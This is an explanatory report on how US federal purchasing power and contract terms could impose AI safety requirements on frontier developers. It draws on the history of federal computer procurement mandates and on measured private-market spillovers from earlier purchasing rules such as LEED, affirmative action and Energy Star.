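# Government purchasing power and AI safety requirements under fragmented US federal contracting

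## How the federal government buys software and how a contract term reaches a developer

Federal procurement is the process by which US government agencies buy goods and services from private companies. Agencies committed about $793 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, counted $812 billion for the same year. The Department of Defense spent $521 billion of an $808 billion total, or nearly two thirds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts' 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). Spending on information technology was much smaller, at $82.1 billion in fiscal 2024, with more than half going to professional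 services, according to *Consolidating Federal Procurement Activities* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

A contract can set a price and also require the supplier to act in certain ways. The federal government's suppliers now include frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A contract with one of them could include a safety requirement, which is a term that obliges the developer to test a model, document it, report changes or incidents, give outside evaluators access, or keep certain safeguards. Whether such a term has any effect depends first on who is buying.

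### Who buys

Each agency buys for itself, but most federal contracts follow a common rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which gives the head of each agency the authority to contract. Under FAR *Subpart 1.6* (2026), only a contracting officer, an official with written authority from the agency, can sign a contract for the government. Before signing, the officer must ensure that the contract meets every applicable law, executive order and regulation. Beyond that, the officer has "wide latitude to exercise business judgment", which allows the officer to add a testing requirement that no rule demands.

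In December 2014, Anne Rung, then head of federal procurement policy, reported in the Obama White House's *Transforming the Marketplace* that the government had more than 3,300 contracting units. She added that one company might hold several thousand federal contracts with nobody managing the relationship as a whole. No recent official count of buying offices is as precise, and the number may well have changed in twelve years. Contracting is still fragmented, though. Stanton (2026), in *GSA to Drive Savings Through Acquisition Shared Services and Solutions Quality Service*, counted more than 229 separate systems that agencies use just to write contracts.

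GSA partly reduces this division through its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated commercial contracts that any agency can order from. But Vought found that less than 20 percent of spending on common goods and services, a category worth $488.9 billion in fiscal 2024, went through GSA.

### The instruments that can carry a requirement

Eight kinds of instrument can put a safety requirement into a federal purchase. The table lists them roughly from highest to lowest legal authority.

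| Instrument | Whom it binds | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Agencies, and suppliers where Congress so provides | Needs an act of Congress, often after years of work |
| Executive order | Executive agencies | A president can sign or revoke one in a day |
| OMB memorandum | Agencies, which carry it out through their own policies | Weeks to issue, months to take effect |
| FAR clause | Every supplier whose contract contains it | Formal rulemaking, commonly a year or more |
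| Agency supplement to the FAR | Suppliers whose contracts with that agency contain its clauses | Formal rulemaking by one agency |
| Class deviation | One agency's contracting officers, and suppliers whose contracts contain the altered text | About a month where model text exists |
| Single solicitation | Companies that bid, and then the winner | Each new purchase |
| Negotiated agreement outside the FAR | The parties that sign | As soon as they agree |

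An executive order or an OMB memorandum does not bind a supplier until someone writes its content into a contract. Tillipman (2026) traces one example in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*. A presidential order against "woke AI" led OMB to issue a memorandum on "Unbiased AI Principles", and the Department of Energy then directed its contracting officers to insert a matching clause that allows termination as a penalty. An agency can be late or do the work badly at each step. OMB's general guidance on buying AI, dated April 3, 2025, gave agencies until December 29 of that year just to update their policies.

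A class deviation lets an agency depart from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) for a whole category of contracts without first completing a formal rulemaking, so it can affect many contracts quickly. FAR Subpart 1.4 allows the head of a civilian agency, or a senior delegate, to approve one unless a law, executive order or regulation forbids it. An agency that expects to need the deviation permanently should propose a change to the FAR.

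The rewriting of the FAR that began in 2025 shows how much faster agencies can adopt deviations than the FAR Council, which maintains the rulebook, can complete formal rulemaking. *FAR Overhaul*, the government's list, shows that the Council released model deviation text for Part 1 on May 2, 2025. Agencies had 30 days to adopt each text. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (Wiley, 2026) reports that the formal proposal for the same part came out on June 23, 2026. That proposal also took up telecommunications rules that had been interim since 2019 and 2020. Meanwhile, the Department of Commerce (2025) had replaced fourteen of its procurement memoranda with one deviation covering every revised part. An agency can drop a deviation within a month, just as it can adopt one, so a safety requirement that rests on a deviation gives a developer less reason to reorganise its work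 than one that rests on a statute.

New rules also take effect slowly in existing contracts. A clause stays in a signed contract until the parties modify it, although the 2026 proposal would let the FAR Council announce that the government will no longer enforce a given clause. An old contract can also lack terms an agency needs. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of 13 AI purchases, describes how the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ordered a planning tool under an existing contract to save time, but that contract's terms left the agency unable to require testing after the award.

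In any contracting instrument, a requirement can be either a pass/fail condition, which excludes companies that do not comply, or a scoring advantage, which raises the rating of bids that comply but lets the others compete. Tillipman thinks the scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because companies adjust to it before anyone announces a mandate. An agency can later turn it into a pass/fail condition.

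### Three routes to a developer

The simplest route is a direct contract between the government and the developer, which binds the developer to its terms. The Department of Defense used this route with four AI companies in July 2025, signing other transaction agreements, which are negotiated and generally fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR).

An agency can also buy access to a model from a reseller or through a cloud platform. The government's contract then binds the intermediary, and the developer is bound only by its own agreement with the intermediary. Vought complains that agencies with little market knowledge get poor prices when they negotiate separately through resellers. There is little reason to expect them to do better on safety terms, which are harder to compare than prices.

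In the third case, the model is part of another company's product. An integrator, a company that assembles systems for agencies from other firms' components, may build a frontier model into an application and sell the application. The buyer may not have asked for AI. Officials told GAO that GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and found that the vendor had added a chatbot on its own initiative. An agency that acquires AI this way is unlikely to have written any contract terms for it.

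The government formally reaches a developer behind an intermediary through a flowdown clause, which the prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, must pass on to its subcontractors. The Department of Energy's clause on unbiased AI flows down to subcontractors at every tier. Even without such a clause, the prime contractor has a reason to pass the obligation on, because a false certification can expose it to liability under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Tillipman concludes that a developer may face the government's requirements without ever signing a government contract.

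A small integrator has an incentive to ask a frontier developer for incident reports or audit rights, but it may lack the bargaining power to get them. If it buys only a few million dollars' worth of model access, the developer can refuse, and the integrator must then find another model or give up the federal work.

### Signatories, rule texts and assessors

Fragmentation, the division of federal buying among many offices, has three components, and an agency can reduce one without changing the other two.

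Because so many officials can sign contracts, thousands of offices can each agree to different terms with the same company. The usual remedy is central buying. GSA now runs an office that will buy for agencies that opt in. GSA's *Centralize* (2026) records 82 new awards worth $95.2 million for fiscal 2026 as of May, which is very little compared with annual contract spending of about $800 billion.

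Because agencies have their own rule texts, a supplier faces different clauses at different agencies. The *FAR Overhaul* list names 34 agencies that have issued their own deviation for Part 1 alone. These agencies worked from the same model text, which limits the differences, but some real ones remain. Under the 2026 proposal, a contracting officer at the Department of Defense could approve a purchase without competition up to $10 million, while the limit at most civilian agencies would be $900,000. Agencies have less shared text to start from for AI terms, and officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that standard government-wide language would help them hold vendors accountable for information security.

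Each office must judge the product for itself, usually without the staff to do it. All five agencies that GAO examined reported trouble getting access to technical experts. Knowledge also gets lost between offices. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but didn't record the problem, so colleagues elsewhere who use the same contract may have to discover it again. For cloud security, the government has a shared programme, FedRAMP, so that each buyer doesn't have to repeat the whole analysis. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates them. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to support evaluations for GSA's shared AI platform, USAi.

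### The leverage condition

A company that cares only about profit will accept a requirement if the margin on the sales at stake (*M*) exceeds the cost of compliance (*C*), or *M* > *C*. Margin is the revenue left after the cost of serving the customer, so a large contract priced barely above that cost gives the buyer less leverage than its total value suggests.

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten agencies each bring a developer $20 million in profit, and that a testing requirement would cost the developer a one-time $50 million. If one agency demands the testing alone, the developer refuses, because complying would cost more than losing that agency's business. The developer would also refuse all ten agencies if they asked one at a time and it treated each request in isolation. If all ten ask together, the developer stands to lose $200 million, so it accepts and keeps $150 million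 after paying for the testing. Three agencies asking together would be enough, since they bring in $60 million.

If each of the ten agencies instead writes its own version of the requirement, and the versions differ so much that each costs another $50 million to meet, the total cost is $500 million. That exceeds the developer's $200 million margin, so it again refuses all of them. If the versions share a core that costs $40 million and each agency's additions cost $10 million, the total is $140 million and the developer still accepts. If each agency's additions cost $16 million, the total reaches $200 million and the developer gains nothing.

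On these numbers, a requirement can work even when many different officials sign the contracts. Ten contracting officers who use the same clause have as much leverage as a single buyer, provided the developer expects all ten to insist on it. Differently worded clauses are a greater danger because they multiply compliance costs, as do separate assessors if each requires its own tests.

Suppose instead that compliance earns a scoring advantage that raises a developer's chance of winning the full $200 million from 40 to 60 percent. The improvement is worth $40 million on average, less than the $50 million cost, so the developer declines. Under a pass/fail condition, refusal would reduce its chance to zero, so compliance would be worth $120 million on average. Tillipman's view that scoring is often stronger at first can still hold, because if rivals comply, the chance of a developer that refuses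 falls well below 40 percent.

A developer that refuses a term gives up the sales, and Tillipman observes that contractors rarely refuse. They lobby, submit comments and litigate over the terms instead. A developer can also build a separate version for the government. If that version costs $30 million in the example, the developer will choose it over the $50 million change to its general product. The agencies then get what they asked for, but the model sold to other customers doesn't change. Tillipman notes, however, that under accessibility rules for federal technology, vendors found it cheaper to keep a single product line, and the federal standard spread to private customers.

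Whether an AI requirement affects only the government's version of a product or every customer's probably depends on what the developer must do to meet it. A developer can change a filter or a standing instruction for one customer at little expense. Training a second frontier model for one customer would cost far more, and a test of a model before its release covers every copy sold afterwards.

The condition applies equally to requirements that remove safeguards, such as the Department of Defense's 2026 demand for "any lawful use", a term that lets the government use a model for every legal purpose regardless of the developer's own policy. But a developer may refuse a profitable contract on principle, or accept an unprofitable one because it hopes for later sales or because private customers value the credential.

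### What a safety requirement can ask for

The possible demands run from paperwork to outside scrutiny of the model itself.

| Requirement | What the developer provides | How a buyer could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A written account of the model's training, tests and known limits | Compare the account with the buyer's own test results |
| Attestation | A signed statement that it follows a set practice | Audit the underlying records |
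| Notice of changes | A warning before a new version replaces the old one | Rerun the same tests at intervals and look for unexplained shifts |
| Incident reporting | An account of each serious failure by a deadline | Check against system logs and other customers' reports |
| Testing by the buyer | Access before the award and during use | Run tests on data the developer has never seen |
| Outside evaluation | Access for a body such as CAISI | Get the result from the evaluator, and confirm that it tested the version on sale |
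| Retained safeguards | Filters, refusals or monitoring that stay in place | Attempt the uses that the safeguards should block |
| Alignment requirement | A model disposed to behave in a specified way | Observe its behaviour across many varied situations |

Documents and attestations are easy to demand, and a buyer with no technical staff can at least confirm that they exist. Their weakness is that the developer supplies both the claim and the evidence. An attestation adds some legal risk for a company that lies, but only if someone discovers the lie. Incident reporting has a similar weakness, since a buyer cannot easily tell whether a developer that reported no incidents had none or failed to report them.

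Testing gives better evidence if the buyer controls the test. OMB's 2025 guidance tells agencies to test with data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble the data the system will handle in use; a vendor with access to the test could tune its model to pass. GSA already runs leading models through fixed performance tests for USAi and tracks the results, partly to learn whether new versions justify their higher prices. A safety test could run on the same schedule, but the contract would have to provide for it. Officials on Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, told GAO that their early contracts lacked clear requirements, so they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables.

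An alignment requirement is the hardest to verify, because it concerns what a model is disposed to do, including in situations that no tester has tried. The clauses on unbiased AI are an early, narrow example of such a requirement. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the standards agency that houses CAISI, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet, because AI services are too varied and complex. A contracting officer who writes an alignment requirement must therefore also choose a test for it, or find an evaluator who can.

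## Central computer purchasing and the first security mandates, 1965 to 1996

From 1965 to 1996 a single agency, GSA, had legal authority over how the federal government bought computers. In the 1980s the government also began to require technical standards for security, network protocols and a programming language in the systems it bought. None of these mandates worked as planned, although the security mandate probably helped put some lasting features into ordinary products.

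### The Brooks Act and its limits

The federal government was the world's largest user of computers in the 1960s. GAO counted 531 federal computer systems in June 1960 and 5,277 ten years later. During this growth, Congress passed the Brooks Act, *Public Law 89-306* (1965), named after Representative Jack Brooks of Texas. The act, approved on October 30, 1965, directed GSA to provide computers to agencies by buying, leasing or transferring them. GSA could also set up shared computing centres and pay for equipment from a common fund, which the agencies would reimburse.

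The Act let GSA delegate the authority to buy individual systems to other agencies, and GSA did so case by case. An agency that planned a large purchase asked for a "delegation of procurement authority", and its own officials could buy the system once GSA approved. Route Fifty's *Without IT Service, agencies are left to their own devices* (1996) lists these approvals among GSA's main oversight tasks, along with reviews of how agencies managed their information systems.

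Under the Act, agencies kept the right to determine their own requirements, write the specifications and choose the types of equipment, and the Act forbade GSA to control how they used it. The Department of Commerce would recommend uniform technical standards to the president, and the Bureau of the Budget, the forerunner of OMB, would settle disputes between GSA and an agency. GSA could therefore refuse permission to buy a computer, but it could not on its own require every federal computer to have, say, an audit log.

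GAO found that central purchasing had produced significant savings and improvements. But ten years after the Act, the title of an October 1975 audit, cited in a later GAO letter, still called for "further actions" to centralise purchasing. Agencies could also get around the law by hiring a contractor to run a computing facility and letting the contractor acquire the machines. GAO's *FEA Procurement of Automatic Data Processing Services* (1976) reports that GSA reinterpreted its responsibilities and extended its reviews to such services after GAO raised the problem.

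The Warner Amendment, named after Senator John Warner of Virginia, exempted the most important military computer systems from the Brooks Act. It was part of the *Department of Defense Authorization Act, 1982* (1981), which became law on December 1, 1981. The exemption covered Defense Department computers used for intelligence, for cryptology related to national security, for command and control of forces, as parts of weapons, or for other purposes critical to military or intelligence missions. Under the U.S. Code, the last of these categories excluded routine business systems such as payroll, finance and logistics.

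The exemption did not make buying faster. GAO's *Warner Amendment Has Not Reduced Defense's Acquisition Time*, published in July 1986, examined the 141 purchases the department had made under the amendment. GAO found that they did not differ significantly from Brooks Act purchases in total time, the share that were competitive, or the procedures followed. The department no longer needed GSA's approval for these purchases but had kept its own process, which suggests that GSA was not the main cause of delay.

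Officials also disagreed about which systems the exemption covered. In a May 1986 review of an Air Force logistics system, GAO asked the department to define the exempt functions more explicitly, but it never did. A supplier could take the question to GSA's board of contract appeals, which had the power to decide whether a purchase fell under the Act, as the court explained in *Cyberchron Corporation v. The United States* (1989).

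The FAR took effect on April 1, 1984, replacing separate rulebooks for defence, civilian and space purchases. GSA kept additional regulations for computers. The government issued most of its technical mandates over the next twelve years, when it had both a common rulebook and a central authority over most computer purchases.

### The Orange Book and "C2 by '92"

The Department of Defense wanted computers that could hold classified data while people without full clearance used the same machine. In the 1970s it paid research contractors to develop them. Late in the decade it decided instead to publish security criteria and evaluate commercial products against them, as Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. Lipner helped review the criteria and later managed a secure product at Digital Equipment, a computer manufacturer. The department set up an evaluation centre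 inside the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981 and published the criteria in August 1983 as the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book.

The criteria sorted products into seven classes, from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Each class combined security functions with assurance, which is the evidence that the functions work as intended. A C2 system had to do four things:

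- identify each user individually;
- keep an audit trail of events that affect security;
- limit each user to the information that user may see;
- prevent one user from recovering data that another user has left behind.

The B classes added mandatory access control, in which the system enforces classification labels that users cannot override. A1 added formal verification of the design.

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) describes five phases of evaluation. First, the manufacturer submitted a proposal. Evaluators commented while the manufacturer developed the product, then analysed the design in depth, and then ran performance and penetration tests on the product. For C2 and B1 products, a final phase covered new versions so that the manufacturer did not have to restart the evaluation for each one.

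Manufacturers soon found that evaluators read the criteria more strictly than they did. The Orange Book asked for little documentation at C2, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on detailed design documents, and manufacturers hired people to write them solely for the evaluation. An early draft of the criteria had listed IBM's security product RACF as an example of C2, but in 1984 RACF received only C1, apparently because it did not clear leftover data. IBM's engineers thought clearing the data would slow the system too much, but a competing product did it and got the C2 rating.

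Evaluation was also slow. By 1990 the centre was completing about five evaluations a year, according to *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of the National Academies' *Computers at Risk*. Lipner counts three in 1989 and four in 1990. Manufacturers took three to six years to develop and release a product, and the evaluation usually came late in that cycle, so a rating often arrived after newer technology had replaced the product. The database company Sybase spent five years building a product to B1 requirements and released it in February 1990. The Air Force adopted it for a system that monitors military airlift and expected to use it for a full year before any evaluation result came out. The centre had not finished writing its criteria for databases.

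On July 15, 1987, an interagency security committee, the NTISSC, made the criteria a government-wide requirement. Its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987) gave agencies and their contractors five years to provide C2 protection on systems whose users had different levels of authorisation. Officials promoted the goal as "C2 by '92". The policy's text covers sensitive unclassified information as well as national security information, so it reached many civilian systems, although Lipner describes it as a policy for national security information.

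The policy required C2 protection but not an NSA-rated product. Each department could also grant its own exceptions if it explained in writing why compliance would cost too much, be technically unsound or delay its operations. The Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems* (1988) repeated the 1992 deadline and let officials substitute physical or administrative safeguards. The head of each military component could approve exceptions, which officials would review whenever they reaccredited the system, at least every three years.

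Many purchases left out the requirement. The National Academies committee collected a small sample of 30 solicitations from 1989. Thirteen specified standards from NSA's centre or from the civilian standards agency, while five had no security requirements. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no conforming products were available. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, quote a participant who recalled that agencies would ask for strong security and then waive or weaken the terms.

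Even so, the number of evaluated products grew. Lipner's yearly totals add up to 30 evaluations from 1984 through 1992 and 46 from 1993 through 1998, with 17 in 1994 alone, so most came after the deadline. He credits the policy with the increase. Most manufacturers submitted their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation, and agencies found it hard to buy a commercial operating system without that rating. The National Academies committee had already reported a widespread belief that the directive encouraged the development of C2 products. Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added the same features anyway.

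A C2 rating also might not cover a computer as an agency actually used it. In 1990, none of the rated computers had been evaluated with network software, but agencies connected many of them to networks, which formally voided the evaluation. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that as late as the summer of 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to stand-alone machines with their floppy drives disabled.

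The higher classes failed commercially. The centre had expected manufacturers to start at C2 and move up as demand grew, but private customers did not want mandatory access control, and few agencies paid for it. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 units of the original version of its A1 system. When it considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, and the company stopped its formal verification work. Lipner cancelled Digital Equipment's A1 project in 1990 because the company expected too few sales. Export controls on the highest classes reduced the potential market further. The leverage condition was not met, because the additional margin was smaller than the cost of compliance.

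Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, partly because the government was too small a market to change how manufacturers built their products. His evidence is strongest for the B and A classes. At C2, the government asked for features that manufacturers could put into a single product for all their customers.

### Network protocols and Ada

The government chose a technology more directly in the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP). In the 1980s, two sets of network protocols, or shared rules for exchanging data, were competing. One was OSI, which the International Organization for Standardization was developing, and the other was TCP/IP, which the internet uses today. GOSIP specified OSI protocols for federal use so that equipment from different manufacturers would work together. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said the standard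 was also meant to stimulate the development of commercial OSI products.

The Department of Commerce published notice of the GOSIP standard on August 24, 1988, according to the Department of Defense's *Open Systems Interconnection Protocols*. According to *GOSIP Overview*, the government adopted the standard on February 15, 1989, and began enforcing it on August 15, 1990. From then on, agencies had to specify GOSIP when they bought new networking products or made major upgrades. Agency heads could waive federal information processing standards, including GOSIP, if compliance would harm an agency's mission or impose a large cost that savings elsewhere in government did not offset. Agencies could also buy and continue to use TCP/IP products in addition to the required ones.

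OSI products developed too slowly to displace a working alternative. The first version of GOSIP covered electronic messaging and file transfer, while TCP/IP products were already available and proven. Testing also came late. In March 1991, seven months after the mandate took effect, *GOSIP Conformance and Interoperation Testing and Registration* (Nightingale, 1991) gave agencies guidelines on specifying tests. In 1994 a federal panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs. On May 15, 1995, the Federal Register's *Profiles for Open Systems Internetworking Technologies* (1995) announced that agencies no longer had to specify GOSIP. NIST then began to base its advice to buyers partly on each protocol's market acceptance.

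The Ada mandate applied only to the Department of Defense. The department sponsored Ada, a programming language designed for reliable and maintainable software, because its systems used hundreds of languages, which made them expensive to maintain. A 1983 memorandum required Ada for new mission-critical systems from 1984, and a 1987 directive widened the policy. In the defence appropriations act for fiscal 1991, Congress required Ada for all of the department's software after June 1, 1991, "where cost effective". An official designated by the Secretary of Defense could grant exemptions.

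The department tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a machine can run, and required contractors to use ones that had passed. The tests gave buyers evidence that a compiler followed the Ada standard, but they could not give Ada the supply of programmers, tools and ready-made components that grew up around C and C++ in the much larger commercial market. The department ended the Ada mandate in April 1997, after a National Research Council committee advised keeping it only for certain warfighting software. Ada remained in use in aircraft and other systems where failures can kill people, because its design suited them.

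### Why Congress reversed course

By the early 1990s, the commercial computer market had outgrown government demand, and rules written for custom-built equipment discouraged commercial suppliers from selling to agencies. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, enacted on October 13, 1994, required agencies to prefer commercial products wherever practicable. Agencies had to research the market before writing specifications and describe what a product should do in terms that commercial products could meet.

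The 1994 Act also limited the terms the government could impose. For commercial purchases, the FAR was to contain, as far as practicable, only clauses that implement a law or executive order or are consistent with standard commercial practice. Regulations that followed in 1995 required contracting officers to obtain a waiver for any term that conflicted with customary practice in the relevant market. Contracting officers therefore had less room to impose a new security requirement unless private customers already demanded it or Congress or the president had ordered it.

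Central approval of computer purchases ended next. In October 1994 Senator William Cohen of Maine published *Computer Chaos*, a report on wasteful federal computer projects, and argued that buying took so long that agencies received outdated technology. GSA did little to defend the system. Robert Woods, one of its commissioners, told Route Fifty in January 1996 that the agency had never tested its Brooks Act management models against measurable results.

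The Information Technology Management Reform Act, later renamed the Clinger-Cohen Act after Cohen and Representative William Clinger, became law on February 10, 1996. Nextgov's *DOD loses bid to expand exemptions* (1996) reports that the law would abolish the Brooks Act and GSA's oversight on August 8. Agencies regained the authority to buy their own systems, and major agencies had to appoint a chief information officer. OMB would oversee their investments through the budget, a less direct control than approving each purchase. The law kept special treatment for the military, and Congress reused the wording of the Warner Amendment to define "national security systems", according to the U.S. Code (2018). Agencies kept their purchasing authority until the White House began to return common purchases to GSA in 2025.

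GAO found in 1986 that military purchases that did not go through GSA had taken just as long, which weakens the case against central approval. But the finding covered only one department, and it did not show what would have happened if that department had also simplified its own procedures.

### What a single buyer could have prevented

Divided buying weakened the C2 policy. Each department granted its own exceptions, and individual offices left the requirement out of their solicitations. The National Academies committee concluded that manufacturers had little incentive to seek ratings when not having rated products did not noticeably reduce their sales. A buyer with control over every solicitation could have made the threat of lost sales more credible. GSA lacked that control even under the Brooks Act, because agencies still decided their own requirements.

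The evaluations were slow for a different reason, which was that a single centre with a small staff rated products for the whole government. Manufacturers avoided a separate test at each agency, but they all had to wait for the same evaluators. Putting more purchases under one buyer would have lengthened the queue unless the government also hired more evaluators. The centre also refused products from foreign companies. European governments built their own schemes, and some American manufacturers then had to go through evaluation twice. Federal purchasing reform could not have removed that duplication, because it arose between countries.

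Any buyer would have faced the same lack of C2 computers as the Air Force. If no product meets a requirement, an agency must wait, pay for development or drop the requirement. A central buyer could have financed a product by promising a large order, but only if manufacturers expected the order to cover the cost. Demand for A1 systems was probably too small for this, even if every interested agency had bought together.

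GOSIP is the clearest case of a mandate that would have failed even with a single federal buyer. Its text was the same for every agency, but it failed because universities and companies already used TCP/IP. Agencies would have needed TCP/IP to communicate with them even if every agency had complied with GOSIP. The Defense Department's Ada mandate met a similar obstacle. The department had far more control over its own contracts than GSA ever had over other agencies, but it could not control which languages commercial programmers learned.

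## Contract conditions whose effects on private markets were measured, 1978 to 2017

Private firms did not follow the government on GOSIP or Ada, but they changed as it wanted under some other purchasing conditions. Economists have measured this for green standards on city buildings in California and for affirmative action rules on federal contractors. The evidence is weaker for energy-saving computers and accessible software, which are closer comparisons for AI models because suppliers sell much the same products to private customers.

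### Green standards for city buildings

Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED) is a rating scheme that the nonprofit US Green Building Council started in 1998. Buildings earn points for features ranging from bike racks to the clean-up of contaminated land. In the 2000s, dozens of California cities adopted green standards, usually LEED, for their own new buildings. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) tested whether private developers in those cities, whom the rules did not cover, then registered more buildings for LEED.

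Cities that adopted such rules were larger, richer and greener than other cities, so comparing the two directly would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel grouped cities by population and by the share of local cars that were Toyota Priuses, a sign of environmental preferences, and compared each adopter only with cities in the same group. The resulting 26 adopters and 180 controls were also similar in income and education. They left out the four largest cities, which had no suitable match, and cities whose rules also covered private construction.

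Each year that a city had a procurement policy in place was associated with 2.1 additional private LEED registrations, or roughly 30 percent of the matched sample's average total of 7.4 for 2001 to 2008. Cities that bordered an adopter but had no policy of their own also saw more private registrations, by about 12 percent on the same measure. The size of the effect depends on the method. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, a digest of an earlier draft, reported that LEED had spread nearly twice as fast in adopting cities.

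Matching cannot rule out an unmeasured cause, such as an influential local architect who promoted both the policy and the private buildings. Simcoe and Toffel therefore also compared the same cities before and after adoption. The gain was not statistically significant for the 26 adopters, but it was for the 80 neighbouring cities, which had not chosen a policy themselves.

Simcoe and Toffel think the policies solved a coordination problem. Architects and contractors had little reason to study for the LEED exam without customers, and developers hesitated to build green without qualified people to hire. A city's guaranteed demand gave the professionals a reason to qualify, and private developers could then hire them. Adopting cities gained about 9 more accredited professionals a year than the matched cities did.

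Two other explanations fit the data less well. If the policies had worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger in greener cities. If they had worked by lowering suppliers' prices, it should have been smaller in large cities, where competition was already strong. Neither pattern appeared. Simcoe and Toffel also found that more accredited professionals led to more private registrations, and that these registrations in turn led to more accredited professionals. They describe this two-way link as necessary for a deadlock, though not sufficient to prove that one existed.

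The cities had no central buyer and each passed its own policy, but about 90 percent of the purchasing rules named LEED, so an architect who qualified for one city's projects could work on another's. This is consistent with the leverage condition, under which separate buyers can act like a single buyer if they all ask for the same thing.

### Affirmative action at federal contractors

Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson issued in 1965, required federal contractors to take active steps against discrimination in hiring. A firm with at least 50 employees and a contract worth at least $50,000 had to write a plan for each of its workplaces, including those that did no work for the government. The plan compared the workforce with the supply of qualified local workers and set goals for closing any gap.

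Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used annual workforce reports from 1978 to 2004 for an event study, which lines firms up by the year of a change and follows them before and after it. The main sample was 36,030 workplaces whose firms became contractors and later stopped. Miller compared them with workplaces that never had contractor status.

Before the first contract, the black share of employees followed the same trend in both groups. Over the next five years, it rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points at the contractors, from a base of about 14 percent. After contractor status ended, growth slowed from about 0.32 to 0.17 points a year, but the share still rose by another 0.8 points over five years.

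After four years without a contract, only about 8 percent of former contractors won one in the following year, and the black share grew just as fast at firms that never won another as at firms that did. It therefore seems unlikely that the share grew because firms were preparing for their next contract. Miller suggests that the rule led employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as job tests and personnel specialists, which they kept because they were useful. The evidence for this is indirect, and Miller cannot exclude other causes, such as new employees referring people they knew.

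A contract also changes a firm in ways unrelated to the rule. Contractors grew, for example, and growing workplaces tend to hire more black workers. Miller found that contractors shrank after losing that status while the black share of their workforce kept rising, so growth alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

A later working draft, *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor, 2022), applied a similar design to the years 2000–2014 and found no effect. Becoming a contractor raised the minority share of employees by at most 0.65 percent of its existing level, compared with nearly 6 percent for the black share in Miller's results. The draft also compared contractors above and below the $50,000 threshold, which helps to separate the effect of the written plan from that of winning a contract, and again found no significant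 effect.

Amano-Patiño and colleagues attribute their result to poor compliance. The enforcement office audited about 1 percent of contractors a year and lost 28 percent of its staff between 2001 and 2010, and even the firms it audited did not measurably change. Enforcement had never been severe, and Miller reports that the government had barred only 43 companies from contracting by 2001. Weaker enforcement, different data or different methods may explain why the later result differs.

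### The 1978 consolidation

Until 1978, thirteen contracting agencies, including the Department of Defense and GSA, enforced the affirmative action rule. Each was generally responsible for particular industries, regardless of which agency had signed the contract. The Labor Department advised them, but the scope and quality of their enforcement varied widely. On October 5, 1978, President Jimmy Carter moved this work and the agencies' enforcement staff to the Labor Department through *Executive Order 12086* (Office of the Federal Register, 1978).

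The change is unusually relevant to fragmentation because it moved only the judging of compliance to a single office. Agencies kept signing their own contracts, and the underlying rule already applied to all of them. No study appears to isolate the effect. Miller's data begin in 1978, so they offer no earlier period for comparison. The order also applied to all contractors at once, and the Reagan administration cut the new office's funding a few years later. A researcher could still test whether the gap closed between industries that had strict enforcers before 1978 and those that had lax ones.

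The single office's authority was also easier to suspend. An executive order of January 21, 2025 suspended most of it, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Putting an End to the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs* (2025), which advocates abolishing the office.

### Energy Star computers

In June 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Energy Star, a voluntary label for computers and monitors that drop into a "sleep" state of 30 watts or less when idle. Manufacturers had seen little demand for this feature. On April 21, 1993, President Bill Clinton signed *Executive Order 12845* (Federal Register, 1993), which required agencies to buy only qualifying personal computers, monitors and printers, starting within 180 days. He argued in the order that the government, as the world's largest purchaser of computer equipment, could speed up the whole market's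 shift to energy-efficient models. Agency heads could grant exemptions case by case but had to report them to GSA every year.

Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues write in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power* that manufacturers paid little attention to the ENERGY STAR label until the order, after which participation "skyrocketed". By the end of 1994, all major manufacturers had joined and more than 2,000 models qualified, according to ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012).

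Both accounts come from people close to federal energy programmes, and neither has a comparison group, because the order reached every manufacturer at the same time. Some of the growth would probably have happened anyway. *Asleep on the job*, an article from the label's early days, reports that 18 firms, including Apple and IBM, had agreed to take part before the logo was due to appear in June 1993. The first standard was also easy to meet, and some desktop computers drew less than 30 watts even in full use.

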